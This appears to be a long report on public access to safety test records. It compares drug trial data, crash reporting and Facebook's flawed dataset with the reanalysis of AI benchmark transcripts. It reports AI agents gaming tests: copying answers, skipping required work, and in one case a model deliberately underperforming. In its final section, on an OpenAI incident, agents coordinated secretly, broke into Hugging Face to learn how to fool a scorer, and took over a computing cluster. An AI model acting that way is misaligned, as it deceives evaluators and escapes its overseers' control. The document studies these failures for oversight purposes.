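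In *Analysis of paroxetine trial sparks debate over access to trial data*, GSK told The Pharmaceutical Journal that the reanalysis did not affect patient safety because the product label had carried clear warnings for more than a decade. GSK has a fair point about the timing. By 2015 the company had agreed to pay $3 billion to settle charges that included unlawful promotion of paroxetine for adolescents. The reanalysis explained in detail how a misleading article was produced, but it came too late to protect most of the patients whose doctors had relied on the article.

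### Publishing every trial

An earlier dispute over paroxetine led to a release that outsiders used sooner. According to *Sharing Individual Participant Data (IPD)*, New York's attorney general sued GSK for fraud in 2004, alleging that the company had suppressed and misreported trial data. GSK settled that year and agreed to post details of all its clinical trials online.

The posted results mattered for a different GSK drug, the diabetes treatment rosiglitazone (Avandia). Between 2005 and 2007, researchers who pooled its trials found growing signs of harm, especially to the heart, and in 2010 the EMA suspended the drug. Doshi and colleagues judge that disclosing unpublished results was critical to uncovering the danger. Sugarman, Loree and colleagues (2014), in *The Efficacy of Paroxetine and Placebo in Treating Anxiety and Depression*, later used the postings to assess paroxetine across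 every GSK-sponsored trial of the drug.

Because the duty covered every trial, GSK could not publish only the favourable ones, and the full set of summaries was enough to raise the alarm about rosiglitazone. An equivalent duty for AI developers would require them to list every safety evaluation they run, with at least the main result. This would be far less ambitious than publishing transcripts and might catch much selective reporting, though it would miss mislabelled failures like those in Study 329.

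European regulators have since gone further. Under Policy 0070, the EMA itself publishes companies' study reports, along with protocols, statistical methods and blank copies of the patient forms. Companies may ask to black out commercially confidential information but must justify each redaction. The agency suspended the policy in 2018 and prepared to relaunch it five years later, according to Citeline's *EMA Looks For Efficiencies For Companies*.

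The relaunched policy initially covered drugs with new active substances and products for Covid-19. Quigley (2024), in *Revised Scope and updated Toolkit*, set out the EMA's plan to extend it. Starting in the second quarter of 2025, the policy would also cover major new uses of existing drugs and all new marketing applications except those for generics and similar copies. The plan includes applications that the agency rejects or the company withdraws. If it left these out, a company could keep its worst results unpublished by withdrawing its application.

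With these documents, outsiders could find the switched outcomes in Study 329 quite quickly, because they could compare the protocol directly with the results. Recoding the suicidal events would be much harder. The policy also covers the future release of data on individual patients, but Mondaq's *EMA relaunches Policy 0070 on publication of clinical data* does not list these data among the published documents.

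### Crash reports without mileage

The closest model for public AI incident reports is probably Standing General Order 2021-01, which the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US federal road safety regulator, issued in 2021. It requires companies to report certain crashes of self-driving vehicles and of cars with "Level 2" driver assistance, which controls steering and speed while a human supervises. NHTSA publishes the reports as data files that anyone can download. California will publish only anonymised totals of its AI incidents, once a year.

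NHTSA warns that several companies may report the same crash with different details, so a researcher who counts each row in the files as a separate crash will overcount.

According to Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*, companies may also claim confidentiality for three fields: the version of the automation feature, whether the car was operating in the conditions the system was designed for, and the narrative of the crash. Consumer Reports, a consumer organisation that tests cars, objects most to the hidden narratives. Suppose a record shows that a driverless car and a van collided at a junction. Without the narrative, readers cannot tell whether the car ran a red light or the van hit it from behind. They also need the version to tell whether the company has since replaced the software. The corresponding fields in an AI test record are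 the model version, the test conditions and the transcript, and a developer would probably want to withhold all three.

An amendment that took effect on 16 June 2025 significantly eased some of the reporting duties, according to Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*. The most important change, described in Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program*, concerns cars with Level 2 assistance that need towing after a crash. Their makers no longer have to report the crash unless somebody died or went to hospital, the car struck a pedestrian or another vulnerable road user, or an airbag deployed. If a car steers itself into a barrier and bends its front axle, the crash can therefore be missing from the data if no airbag deploys and nobody needs to go to hospital. Reported crashes could fall after June 2025 without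 any improvement in the cars, so anyone comparing years would first have to remove crashes that no longer require a report from the earlier files.

Even perfect crash reports would not show which company's cars are safer, because the order does not collect the miles they drive. Suppose company A's cars crash 40 times in 50 million miles and company B's crash 10 times in 5 million. B's rate is 2 crashes per million miles, two and a half times A's rate of 0.8, but the crash reports alone would show only that A had four times as many crashes.

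Mileage is the denominator of the crash rate, so a company that chooses to publish it supplies half of the calculation by which the public judges it. Even with mileage, the rates may not be comparable. If B drives in crowded city centres and A on quiet suburban roads, B's cars might be just as good. Ten crashes is also a small number, which chance could produce with a true rate anywhere from about 1 to 3.7 per million miles. A law on AI incidents that copied the order would need to add a measure of use, such as the number of agent runs, broken down by the kind of task. Otherwise the most popular model would tend to look the most dangerous.

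### Half of Facebook's American users

In 2020 Facebook released one of the largest datasets in the history of social science to academics through Social Science One, a group that arranges researchers' access to company data. According to the launch statement, reproduced in infoDOCKET's *Unprecedented Facebook URLs Dataset Now Available For Academic Research*, the dataset contained more than 10 trillion numbers about 38 million web links shared on the platform. The numbers were summaries that Facebook had computed from its own logs, so the researchers could not recalculate them.

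Researchers used Facebook's data for about two years before anyone noticed that roughly half of its US users were missing, Feinberg reported in The Independent. The missing users were probably less politically polarised than the rest, according to press accounts in Slashdot's *Facebook Admits It Sent Misinformation Researchers Flawed Data*. A study of political behaviour could therefore have made Americans look more divided than they were.

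Fabio Giglietto, a researcher at the University of Urbino, found the fault after Facebook happened to publish a separate report in August 2021 on its most widely viewed content. He compared the report with the academic dataset, and the two did not match. According to Engadget, Facebook blamed a technical error and said the data on users outside the United States were accurate.

There is no sign that Facebook did this deliberately. Skilled researchers with a strong interest in the data had worked on them for two years without discovering from the dataset alone that half the country was missing. Giglietto needed a second record of the same activity to find the gap. Bills for computing time might serve as a second record of an AI developer's tests.

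An omission does much less damage when researchers know about it, because they can correct for it. Facebook disclosed that the dataset covered only links that people had shared publicly at least 100 times. Allen's *Examining potential bias in large-scale censored data* worked out the effect of this threshold. The dataset overstated fake news's share of clicks by as much as four times, because people who see fake news are more likely to share it publicly than people who see other material. Nobody could correct for the missing users until their absence came to light. Allen's team then repeated the analysis, and according to the paper's addendum, the main result survived.

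Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor and former co-chair of Social Science One, called the error a breach of Facebook's promises and argued that governments should force platforms to share data securely. The EU has since given vetted researchers a legal way to get such data. A legal mandate would give researchers a remedy when a company releases incorrect data, but only if someone notices the error.

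### Who can use the data, and who has to respond

Sceptics of open data had predicted several of these difficulties. Michael Gurstein, who studied how communities use information technology, argued in *Open Data* (2010) that access does little for people who lack the education or money to use the data. In a text that Clift (2010) recommended to an open-government mailing list, he described what happened after officials in Bangalore digitised land records. Mainly better-off people and companies used the records, often to acquire land from the poor.

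The drug cases support half of his argument. In 2012 Doshi and colleagues knew of only three other independent groups that had based a review entirely or mostly on study reports and similar regulatory documents. A patient with no training in coding the 77,000 pages of forms would have learned nothing from them. But patients needed only a few capable readers who didn't work for the manufacturer. People with diabetes benefited from the rosiglitazone analyses without opening a data file. The Bangalore example is more troubling, because the capable readers there had interests opposed to those of the people in the records.

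In *The New Ambiguity of "Open Government"*, Yu and Robinson (2012) argue instead that a government can publish useful data and remain unaccountable, and may then take credit for openness it has not practised. Their example is Budapest, where machine-readable transit timetables let Google plan bus journeys while Hungary was sliding into authoritarian rule. They accept that data can serve accountability, and cite OpenSecrets, a website that has let Americans search campaign donations since 1998. But they object to using the word "open" for both useful data and accountable government.

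Companies can exploit the same confusion. Roche described its 3,200 pages as proof of its "commitment to transparency" while holding back the rest. This was worse than the timetables, because the pages were about the right subject and looked like an answer to the reviewers' request. Even the reviewers did not immediately realise that the set was incomplete. An AI developer that released a million test answers could earn similar praise even if it left out every test of the dangerous abilities that worried people. Yu and Robinson's warning does not apply to the GSK settlement, however, which required the company to post all its trials.

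In his reply to Yu and Robinson, *The Uncertain Relationship Between Open Data and Accountability*, Tiago Peixoto thought they had overlooked what has to happen after release. He added two conditions, publicity and political agency. Roughly, the information has to reach the public, and people need some way to make the institution answer for it. His second condition is close to the last of the five conditions for a real check, that someone can act on the result.

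The aftermath of Study 329 bears him out. The reanalysis appeared in a leading medical journal and attracted plenty of attention, but the psychiatric journal that had printed the original article was able to ignore it, and did so for ten years. In September 2025 a lawyer who had represented bereaved families sued the journal's owner and publisher. Three weeks later the journal attached an expression of concern, a formal warning to readers, to the article, which had by then been cited 451 times, according to Retraction Watch's *Controversial Paxil “Study 329” earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher* (2025). The notice did not specify the concerns. In March 2026 a judge dismissed the suit because the lawyer had not shown that a journal article counts as a consumer product, as Retraction Watch's *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil ‘Study 329’* (2026) reported, and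 the journal had still not finished its review.

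## What reanalysis of published AI test records has found

Researchers have found it easier to reanalyse AI tests than the Tamiflu and paroxetine trials, because they mostly use records that were already published or that they produced themselves. They have found errors in many tests, including a well-known one in which half the tasks were faulty. But most of this work covers public tests of general ability, and very little covers the tests that developers run to decide whether a model is dangerous.

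### Bad questions and mismeasured abilities

The position paper *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* came with OpenEval, a public archive of test answers covering more than 160,000 questions. Its creators converted some of the answers from records that other projects had released. In the paper, they used the archive to try out methods that examiners have long applied to tests for people.

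The simplest method measures each question's difficulty and discrimination. Difficulty is the share of models that answer the question correctly. Discrimination is the correlation, across models, between answering it correctly and scoring well on all the other questions. A good question has high discrimination, because strong models tend to get it right and weak ones don't. If discrimination is near zero, the question doesn't help separate strong models from weak ones. If it is negative, the better models do worse on the question, which is a reason to check for a wrong answer key or ambiguous wording.

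The OpenEval team calculated both figures for 567 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on many academic subjects, using answers from 66 models that predate November 2023. One question had a discrimination of 0.84, but on two others, some models that did well on the rest of the exam did worse than weaker models. MMLU-Pro, a harder, expert-reviewed successor, had a smaller share of weak questions, though it still had some. Many of its questions were also too easy for the 72 newer models in the sample. A low figure is only a reason to look at a question, and a few examples don't establish how common bad questions are. But anyone with the rows can use these figures to decide which questions to check first.

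A more troubling result came from bAbI Task 15, an older test of basic deduction. A typical puzzle states that wolves are afraid of mice and that Emily is a wolf, then asks what Emily is afraid of. The team grouped about 1,000 of these puzzles by which models got them right. In a test of deduction, it shouldn't matter which animal is the answer. But all 240 puzzles with the answer "sheep" were in one group, 326 of the 332 with the answer "wolf" were in another, and nearly all the "mouse" and "cat" puzzles were in a third. The scores therefore depended partly on which animals a model was inclined to name. For example, a model might say "wolf" simply because people are often afraid of wolves.

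A developer who cited a high average on this test as proof of reasoning would be making an honest mistake. A safety test could mislead in the same way if, for example, it measured little more than a model's reaction to the word "bomb".

These methods were designed for people who sit an exam separately. Many AI models share training data or were built from one another, so 66 models provide less evidence than 66 unrelated students would. The OpenEval team repeated the MMLU-Pro analysis with different sets of models and the figures barely changed, but the team acknowledges that this does not make the models independent.

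### A two-point difference

Item-level data are useful even when every question is sound. Suppose a developer gives an old and a new version of a model the same 1,000 questions about dangerous biology. The old version gets 80% right and the new one 82%. The developer might naturally state that the difference is within the margin of error, so there is no evidence that the new version knows more.

A reader with only the averages has to treat the two scores as separate samples, each with its own random error. For a score *p* on *n* questions, the variance (a measure of that error) is *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*:

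- Old version: 0.80 × 0.20 / 1,000 = 0.000160
- New version: 0.82 × 0.18 / 1,000 = 0.000148

The variances of independent results add, so the variance of the difference is 0.000308. Its square root, the standard error, is about 0.0175, or 1.75 percentage points. This is the typical size of a difference due to chance alone. Dividing the observed difference of 2 points by the standard error gives a *z* of about 1.1. If the two versions were equally knowledgeable, a gap at least this large would appear about one time in four. Researchers usually want a *z* of about 2, which corresponds to one time in 20, so the developer's claim seems to hold.

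With the rows, the reader can compare the versions question by question. Suppose the counts are as follows:

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 770 | 30 |
| Old version wrong | 50 | 150 |

The versions had the same result on 920 questions, so only the other 80 help show which is better. If the versions knew equally much, each of those 80 would be equally likely to favour either one, like a coin toss. In 80 tosses, the number of heads minus the number of tails has a standard deviation of √80, or about 8.9. The actual difference is 50 − 30 = 20, so *z* = 20 / 8.9, or about 2.2. Chance would produce a gap this large only about one time in 40. Statisticians call this paired comparison McNemar's test.

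The first calculation gave a weaker result because it allowed for one version getting easier questions, which cannot happen when both versions get the same questions. Its standard error was 1.75 points, or 17.5 questions, about twice the 8.9 questions in the paired test.

The two averages, 80% and 82%, fit many other tables too. If the new version gained 20 questions and lost none, *z* would be 4.5. If the versions disagreed on 380 questions, with 200 favouring the new one and 180 the old, *z* would be only 1.0. The averages alone don't show which of these happened, but the developer can tell from the per-question results with no extra work.

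A *z* of 2.2 doesn't prove danger. The paired test assumes the questions are independent, so if 40 of the 50 gains came from rewordings of a single question, the evidence would be much weaker. Some of the 80 results might also flip if the developer ran the test again. But a reader who has the rows can read those 50 questions to see what the new version has learned.

### Cheaper reruns

Outsiders can also check a claim by running the test themselves, but testing agents is expensive. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) looked for a way to test them on fewer tasks. The study used results from Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on computer tasks done with typed commands, and the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a public comparison of agents in several fields. Running one agent through the study's HAL tests cost a median of about $800.

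Ndzomga's rule keeps only the tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents passed, since a task that everyone passes or everyone fails cannot separate a better agent from a worse one. The rule removed 44% to 70% of the tasks, depending on the benchmark. On each of the seven benchmarks where enough tasks remained, the agents' ranking stayed close to their ranking on the full test, with a rank correlation of about 0.9 or higher (1 means an identical order).

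The study was possible only because both leaderboards publish a result for every agent on every task. Ndzomga points out that most benchmarks do not. Ndzomga had worked on HAL and so was not entirely an outsider, but the recommendation would help anyone. It is that benchmark operators should publish their results, which they have already computed, in one plain file with a row for each agent and task.

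The shorter tests are of limited use for safety and better suited to comparing companies' models. They predicted agents' rankings much more reliably than their actual scores, and Ndzomga advises against using the method for absolute claims about ability. Many safety claims are absolute, such as the claim that a model is not capable enough to help build a weapon. The rule also drops the tasks that almost no agent has passed, where a new dangerous ability would probably first appear.

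### Scores that were too high

For an agent, a row of results may contain only "passed" or "failed", and checking it requires the transcript. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (HAL), ran nine models through HAL's nine benchmarks for about $40,000 and released the transcripts of all 21,730 runs. They had GPT-5 read 2,184 of the transcripts with Docent, a program for searching transcripts. They wrote a rubric for recognising each behaviour of interest, such as breaking an explicit instruction, and improved it after testing it.

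The team also found a fault in τ-Bench Airline, a test in which an agent acts as an airline's customer service representative, talks to a simulated customer and has to follow the airline's written policy. They had spent about $1,000 running an agent from the benchmark's official code before they found in the transcripts that the worked examples it gave each model came from the test itself. They threw out all of that agent's scores. They could not have found the problem from the scores alone, because seeing some of the answers can raise a model's score just as greater ability would.

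On AssistantBench, a test of web research, agents came across the correct answer online eight times, in a copy of the test's data or in a scientific paper. In at least two of those cases, the agent did not use it. Counting every leaked answer as cheating would therefore overstate the problem, so someone has to read what the agent did next.

Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, found newer models taking similar shortcuts. They generated most of their transcripts themselves and built AI readers to look for four faults: answers the agent could access, tasks it could pass by guessing, unclear instructions about answer format, and broken tools. They confirmed flaws in five widely used benchmarks.

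CORE-Bench tests whether an agent can reproduce published research. In one task, GPT-5.4 had to run three programs and report the labels of two lines on the resulting graph. It opened the program that draws the graph, read the labels there and never ran the three programs. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether an agent can repair faults in real software, Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the human programmers' later repair in the project's history and copied it, including their comments. Neither agent demonstrated the skill that its test is supposed to measure.

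### Scores that were too low

In a test of dangerous abilities, a score that is too low is a more serious error than one that is too high, because it makes a dangerous model look safe. The best example comes from an analysis published in October 2025 by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The institute studied 6,390 transcripts from its own private hacking tests. Nine models, whose names it withheld, had each made ten attempts at each of 71 tasks, which involved finding a hidden string of text.

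The institute's staff began by reading some of the failed attempts. They then used ordinary software to record the length of every transcript and which tools the model had used. About 30% of one model's transcripts were around 800 messages long. In these, 95% of the model's messages were versions of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". The model was typing its refusals into the tool for submitting answers, which it used 60,000 times in 710 attempts.

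The scoring had counted those refusals as failures to hack. The model's score therefore reflected its willingness as well as its ability, and it might have solved many more tasks for someone who found a way around the refusals. The institute could not say how many more.

Message lengths and tool-use counts were enough to signal a problem here. A developer could publish these figures without exposing any dangerous content. They would not reveal subtler faults, but they would be easy to add to a system card.

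Faulty tasks also lower scores. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, returned to τ-Bench Airline with 13 models. They searched for tasks that almost every agent failed, or that the more capable agents failed more often than the others. They had two AI models read transcripts alongside the airline's policy and the answer key, and then checked every task by hand. Of the 50 tasks, 25 turned out to be faulty:

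- In nine, the answer key contradicted the policy that the agent had to follow.
- In eight, the customer's instructions were ambiguous.
- In eight, the database or the grading contained an error.

The benchmark's usual score is the chance that an agent succeeds at a task five times out of five. Without the faulty tasks, the average rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. Some rise was inevitable because the search had begun with tasks that agents failed. The two figures imply that agents averaged less than 2% on the removed tasks, so the corrected score depends heavily on whether those tasks really were faulty. There is good independent evidence that they were. A team at Amazon had already checked the same benchmark by hand, and 20 of the 24 tasks it rejected were also on Kirgis and colleagues' list.

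### Equal scores for very different conduct

A failed task usually scores zero, no matter how the agent failed. In HAL's airline transcripts, Claude Opus 4.1 charged $2,010 to the wrong payment method for a customer whose budget was $1,000. An agent that had given up on the booking would have scored the same. These runs used the official agent, which was faulty, so their scores can't be used, but the purchases are still worth knowing about.

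Kirgis and colleagues looked for a related weakness in the 13 of 25 sound airline tasks where the simulated customer pressed the agent to break the rules. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo scored similarly on the benchmark, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in and grant a refund, credit or upgrade against the policy. A company comparing only their benchmark scores would not have seen this difference.

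Some differences appear only in the chain of thought. Kirgis and colleagues gathered cases from other researchers, including one in which OpenAI's o3 reasoned that doing well on physics questions would bring a penalty, so it should answer wrongly on purpose. In item-level data, a deliberate mistake looks the same as an accidental one. If developers release answers and scores but not the reasoning, outsiders will find it hard to detect a model that hides what it can do.

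### How reliable the AI readers are

Reading thousands of long transcripts by hand is impractical. In the reanalysis of Study 329, reviewing a third of the patients' forms took about a thousand hours. Using AI models is far cheaper. The UK AI Security Institute paid about £30 to have GPT-4.1 check 90 long transcripts for one type of statement. At that price, checking all 6,390 would have cost roughly £2,000.

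However, the readers make many mistakes. The table gives precision, the share of a reader's flags that people confirmed, and recall, the share of real cases, as judged by people, that the reader found.

| Study | What the reader looked for | AI reader | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kapoor and colleagues | Broken instructions, AssistantBench | GPT-5 | 87% | Not measured |
| | Broken instructions, τ-Bench | GPT-5 | 94% | Not measured |
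| | Agents checking their own work, CORE-Bench | GPT-5 | 100% | Not measured |
| Kirgis and colleagues | Faulty tasks | GPT-5 | 66% | 92% |
| | | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 96% |
| Mohl and colleagues | Answers within reach | GPT-5.4 | 39% | 70% |
| | | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 62% | 42% |
| | Guessable tasks | GPT-5.4 | 62% | 93% |
| | | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69% | 44% |
| | Unclear answer format | GPT-5.4 | 37% | 25% |
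| | | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 31% | 45% |
| | Broken tools | GPT-5.4 | 16% | 74% |
| | | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12% | 17% |

The UK institute's staff only spot-checked their AI reader, so they have no measured error rate for it. Kapoor and colleagues hand-checked 31 to 49 flags per rubric but did not look for missed cases, because that would have meant reading long transcripts in which the AI had flagged nothing. Their high figures therefore don't show that their AI reader caught most cases.

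Precision is low partly because faults are rare. Suppose that 30 of 1,000 transcripts contain a broken tool. GPT-5.4 would find about 22 of them. It would also wrongly flag about 11% of the sound transcripts, or 107, so roughly five flags in six would be wrong. This is tolerable if a person then checks all 129 flags, which is much less work than reading 1,000 transcripts. But publishing the raw count of flags as the number of faults would overstate the true number more than fourfold.

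Many false alarms came from a lack of background on the tests. GPT-5.4 often flagged missing software in CORE-Bench as a fault, although installing the software is part of the task. It also flagged the ordinary back-and-forth of a customer service test as an information leak. Human outsiders would have the same trouble with raw transcripts if a developer released them without explaining how the test was supposed to work.

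The human judgments are not entirely reliable either. Mohl and colleagues' reviewers could see the AI's verdict when they gave their own, which may have made the AI readers look more accurate than they are. The study had only ten confirmed cases of broken tools, too few to estimate recall precisely. In Kirgis and colleagues' study, the two human teams disagreed about 9 of the 50 airline tasks.

Sceptics object that if one AI system's test results need checking, so does a second AI system's reading of them, and so on without end. Kirgis and colleagues reply that looking for one behaviour in a finished transcript is much easier than carrying out a task over thousands of steps. This is a good answer when the AI reader flags suspicious passages, since a person can then confirm or reject each one, but it is weak when the reader finds nothing. Recall is as low as 17% for some faults, so a clean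 result may only mean that the reader missed them. Mohl and colleagues accept that their readers are unlikely to prove any test free of problems.

### How many transcripts a checker needs

Mohl and colleagues also calculated how many transcripts must be read to rule out a common fault. If 5% of a test's transcripts are faulty and a human reviewer notices 80% of the faults, the chance of finding a fault in a randomly chosen transcript is 0.05 × 0.8, or 4%. The chance of finding none in 75 is 0.96⁷⁵, or about 5%. A reviewer who finds none in 75 can therefore be fairly confident that the true rate is below 5%. An AI reader that detects only half the faults would need to read about 120 for the same confidence.

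These numbers are encouragingly small, but a handful of samples is too few. The EU's AI Office is supposed to receive a "few" random samples per evaluation. If that means five, even a perfect reader would have about a three-in-four chance of missing a fault that affects 5% of transcripts, so the office would do well to ask for more.

Rare behaviour requires far more transcripts. To rule out behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 runs, a reader who never missed an instance would need about 3,000 transcripts without one. The calculation also assumes that the transcripts are a random sample, not chosen by the developer.

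### Whose tests these were

HAL's benchmarks cover programming, research, web browsing and customer service. Mohl and colleagues included one benchmark on hacking, but it too was public. The UK institute tested for a dangerous ability but did not release the transcripts or the names of the models, so nobody else can repeat its analysis. In nearly all this work, academics or institutes ran the tests, and often the same people analysed the records. Outsiders still rarely reanalyse a developer's own safety evaluation.

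The results are still a reason to doubt developers' averages. The UK institute's staff specialise in testing for danger, yet their results contained a serious fault. Companies that test under pressure to release a model have probably had the same problem at times. They may find and correct such faults before they publish, but outsiders cannot tell whether they do. Kirgis and colleagues want developers to release transcripts of their internal evaluations by default, with restricted access where necessary.

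Summaries can also omit the results of tests run with safeguards, or of those run without them. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025), from the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, distinguishes between the model that users get and the same model before its developer adds safeguards, such as training it to refuse harmful requests and filtering its inputs and outputs. Tests without safeguards estimate what the model could do for an attacker who gets past them, while tests with safeguards estimate how hard they would be to get past.

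Either result can mislead on its own. Suppose the finished model gives a useful answer to only 3% of questions about making a nerve agent. It may be unable to answer the rest, in which case an attacker would gain little by stealing it. Or it may be able to answer most of them but refuse, in which case safety depends entirely on the refusals and on keeping the model secure. These cases call for different precautions, but the 3% figure doesn't distinguish between them.

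In March 2025, Bowen and colleagues reviewed what six developers had reported:

| Developer and model | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o1 | Detailed results | Detailed results |
| Anthropic, Claude 3 and 3.5 | Whether a "low-refusal" version crossed set thresholds | Nothing |
| Google, Gemini 1.5 | Nothing | More refusals than before, but no rates |
| Meta, Llama 3.1 | One sentence on weapons risks, unclear which version | Same sentence |
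| Alibaba, Qwen2 | Nothing | A brief test on topics such as crime and fraud |
| DeepSeek, V3 | Nothing | Nothing |

The table shows how much a developer could leave out while still appearing to report on safety. Only OpenAI's report let readers compare the two versions. Companies have since replaced all these models, so the table is not a guide to current system cards.

Item-level data would have cleared up some of the vagueness. Anthropic did not define "low-refusal", but readers could have used the data to count how often that version refused. Meta described some of its hacking tests as run "without guardrails", although the models kept refusing requests, and the data would have shown how much the refusals lowered the scores. For Gemini 1.5, complete records of the tests in Google's report would not have helped, because those tests covered only the version with safeguards. Outside evaluators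 could rarely provide the missing results, since they too mostly tested finished models.

Bowen and colleagues therefore want the law to require developers to report both sets of results. Developers would send the details to approved government bodies but would have to disclose only a minimum to the public, partly because a full account of what a model can do without safeguards could be dangerous.

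## What outside investigators learned from the raw records of an incident

In August 2026, three outside investigators finished studying OpenAI's raw records of the break-in at Hugging Face. They corrected the public account of why the agents had attacked Hugging Face. They also found that the transcripts OpenAI first gave them covered only about 30% of the relevant activity. The case is probably the best evidence so far of what outsiders can learn from the logs of an AI incident and what else they need.

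### The break-in

On 7 July OpenAI started running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a hacking test in which each agent must use a particular flaw in a program to obtain a hidden string of text. OpenAI intended to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet. The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its tasks are impossible, and agents stuck on one of these began to look for ways to cheat. They discovered that they could leave each other messages in a shared store of software packages. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used this message board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI later reported that between 11 and 13 July the agents got into the systems that run Hugging Face's service and downloaded four private collections of code. On 17 July,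 the day after Hugging Face announced the break-in, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to find out whether its own data were affected. OpenAI did not find evidence that the attackers were its own agents until 20 July.

### Six days at OpenAI

According to KQED, California's law did not require OpenAI even to report the hack. The company could largely set the terms on which outsiders saw its records. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research agreed on terms with OpenAI on 29 July and began work that evening. METR took no payment, but the team used about $400,000 in free credits for OpenAI's models to analyse the records.

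OpenAI set the period the team could examine, 26 June to 13 July. The agreement listed seven questions. Six covered the models involved, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, any concealment and any collaboration. OpenAI added the seventh, whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour. The agreement did not cover how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well the company had responded.

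By the end of their third visit, the investigators' main evidence was a copy of the message board and a set of about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full chains of thought. The message board had 1.2 million entries, which fitted together into more than 70,000 messages and files. The investigators had also talked in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

OpenAI at first planned only a single two-day visit, for which it selected about 80 transcripts and supplied a partial reconstruction of the message board. The investigators asked for more and received about 200 further transcripts and, late on the final day, the full message board. OpenAI had picked these roughly 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the steps in the intrusion, so the investigators could not tell from them how many relevant transcripts the search had missed.

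On their second visit, they measured the gap by drawing 100 messages at random from the board and searching the transcripts for the agent that wrote each one. Of the 15 messages about the Hugging Face attack, they traced only three. OpenAI searched harder and found six, then repeated the search with about 300 such messages and traced a quarter of them. Allowing for some missed matches, both sides concluded that the transcripts held roughly 30% of the activity.

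OpenAI had earlier preferred to go ahead without a fuller set of transcripts because assembling one would take substantial extra time. METR had agreed on condition that its report described the gap. After seeing a draft that did so, OpenAI invited the team back and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of them already in the first set. They covered every ExploitGym run by the two models from 7 to 13 July that mentioned the message board, a selection rule the investigators could check.

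The investigators then repeated their test and matched 99 of 100 random messages to an agent in the enlarged set. If agents outside the set had written 5% of the messages, the chance of matching 99 or more would have been about 4%. The set was therefore nearly complete, at least for agents that used this board.

On the third visit, the investigators learned from the extra transcripts that "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing in the messages, was an agent's name, usually that of a coordinator that had organised work for hundreds of others. They had previously taken it for a stage in one of the agents' projects. They had also been unsure how sophisticated the coordination was, because they often had a message without the transcripts of the agent that wrote it or the agents that read it. Once they had those transcripts, they could follow a project from the first suggestion to the result.

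As with Facebook's incomplete dataset, it took a second record of the same activity, here the message board, to reveal the omission.

### What the public learned

Early public accounts gave few details. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) noted on 24 July that neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face had given the exact date of the attack. NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* reported OpenAI's statement that two of its most capable models were responsible and that it was still investigating. Hugging Face soon published a count of the automated actions on its systems, and OpenAI described its agents' message boards at a security conference on 5 August. But accounts such as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* still said the agents' goal was to steal the test answers.

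METR found that this was mostly wrong. Within hours of finding each other, the agents worked out how to produce the correct string for any task, but they expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and fail them for obtaining it the wrong way. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked so they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. As far as METR could tell, an agent could have submitted the string and received full marks.

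The correction matters for prevention. Removing the impossible tasks would probably help more than making the answers harder to find. If the agents had wanted the answers, OpenAI could have reduced the danger by hiding them better, but agents that already have the answers and want to deceive an examiner would attack anyway.

The evidence for this motive comes from the message board as well as from chains of thought, which can be an unreliable guide to why a model acts. Between the evening of 9 July and the start of the attack, most activity on the board went into three ways of getting cheating past the scorer, and the attack grew out of that work.

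The transcripts also contain evidence about whether the agents recognised that they were doing something wrong, which Hugging Face's server logs could not have settled. Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task, and a few expressed ethical doubts, but this rarely changed what they did. One agent reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another refused to take part. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

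Cotra later said the investigation had changed her view of the attack. According to Platformer, the attack had involved more agents and message boards than people had known, and some agents had volunteered to end their runs early to help the others.

### Two reports on the same attack

OpenAI published its own report on the same day as METR, 26 August. It ran to 37 pages and METR's to 91, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. OpenAI covered a longer period and said more about its staff, including the warnings they had received:

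- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and noticed that agents were reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, a monitoring alert led staff to an ExploitGym run. The staff on call decided that they did not need to stop it.
- On 4 July, heavy use by the agents knocked out the package store. Staff discovered the next day that someone had gained administrator control of it, and they took it offline.
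- On 7 July, after repairs, OpenAI resumed its hacking tests.

METR could not have compiled this list, because the agreement excluded OpenAI's safeguards and response. The dates also excluded the events of 19 July, when agents took administrator control of a computing cluster at OpenAI itself. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims. The public therefore has only OpenAI's account of the missed warnings and the second break-in. That account is unflattering, which makes it more believable, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether there were other warnings.

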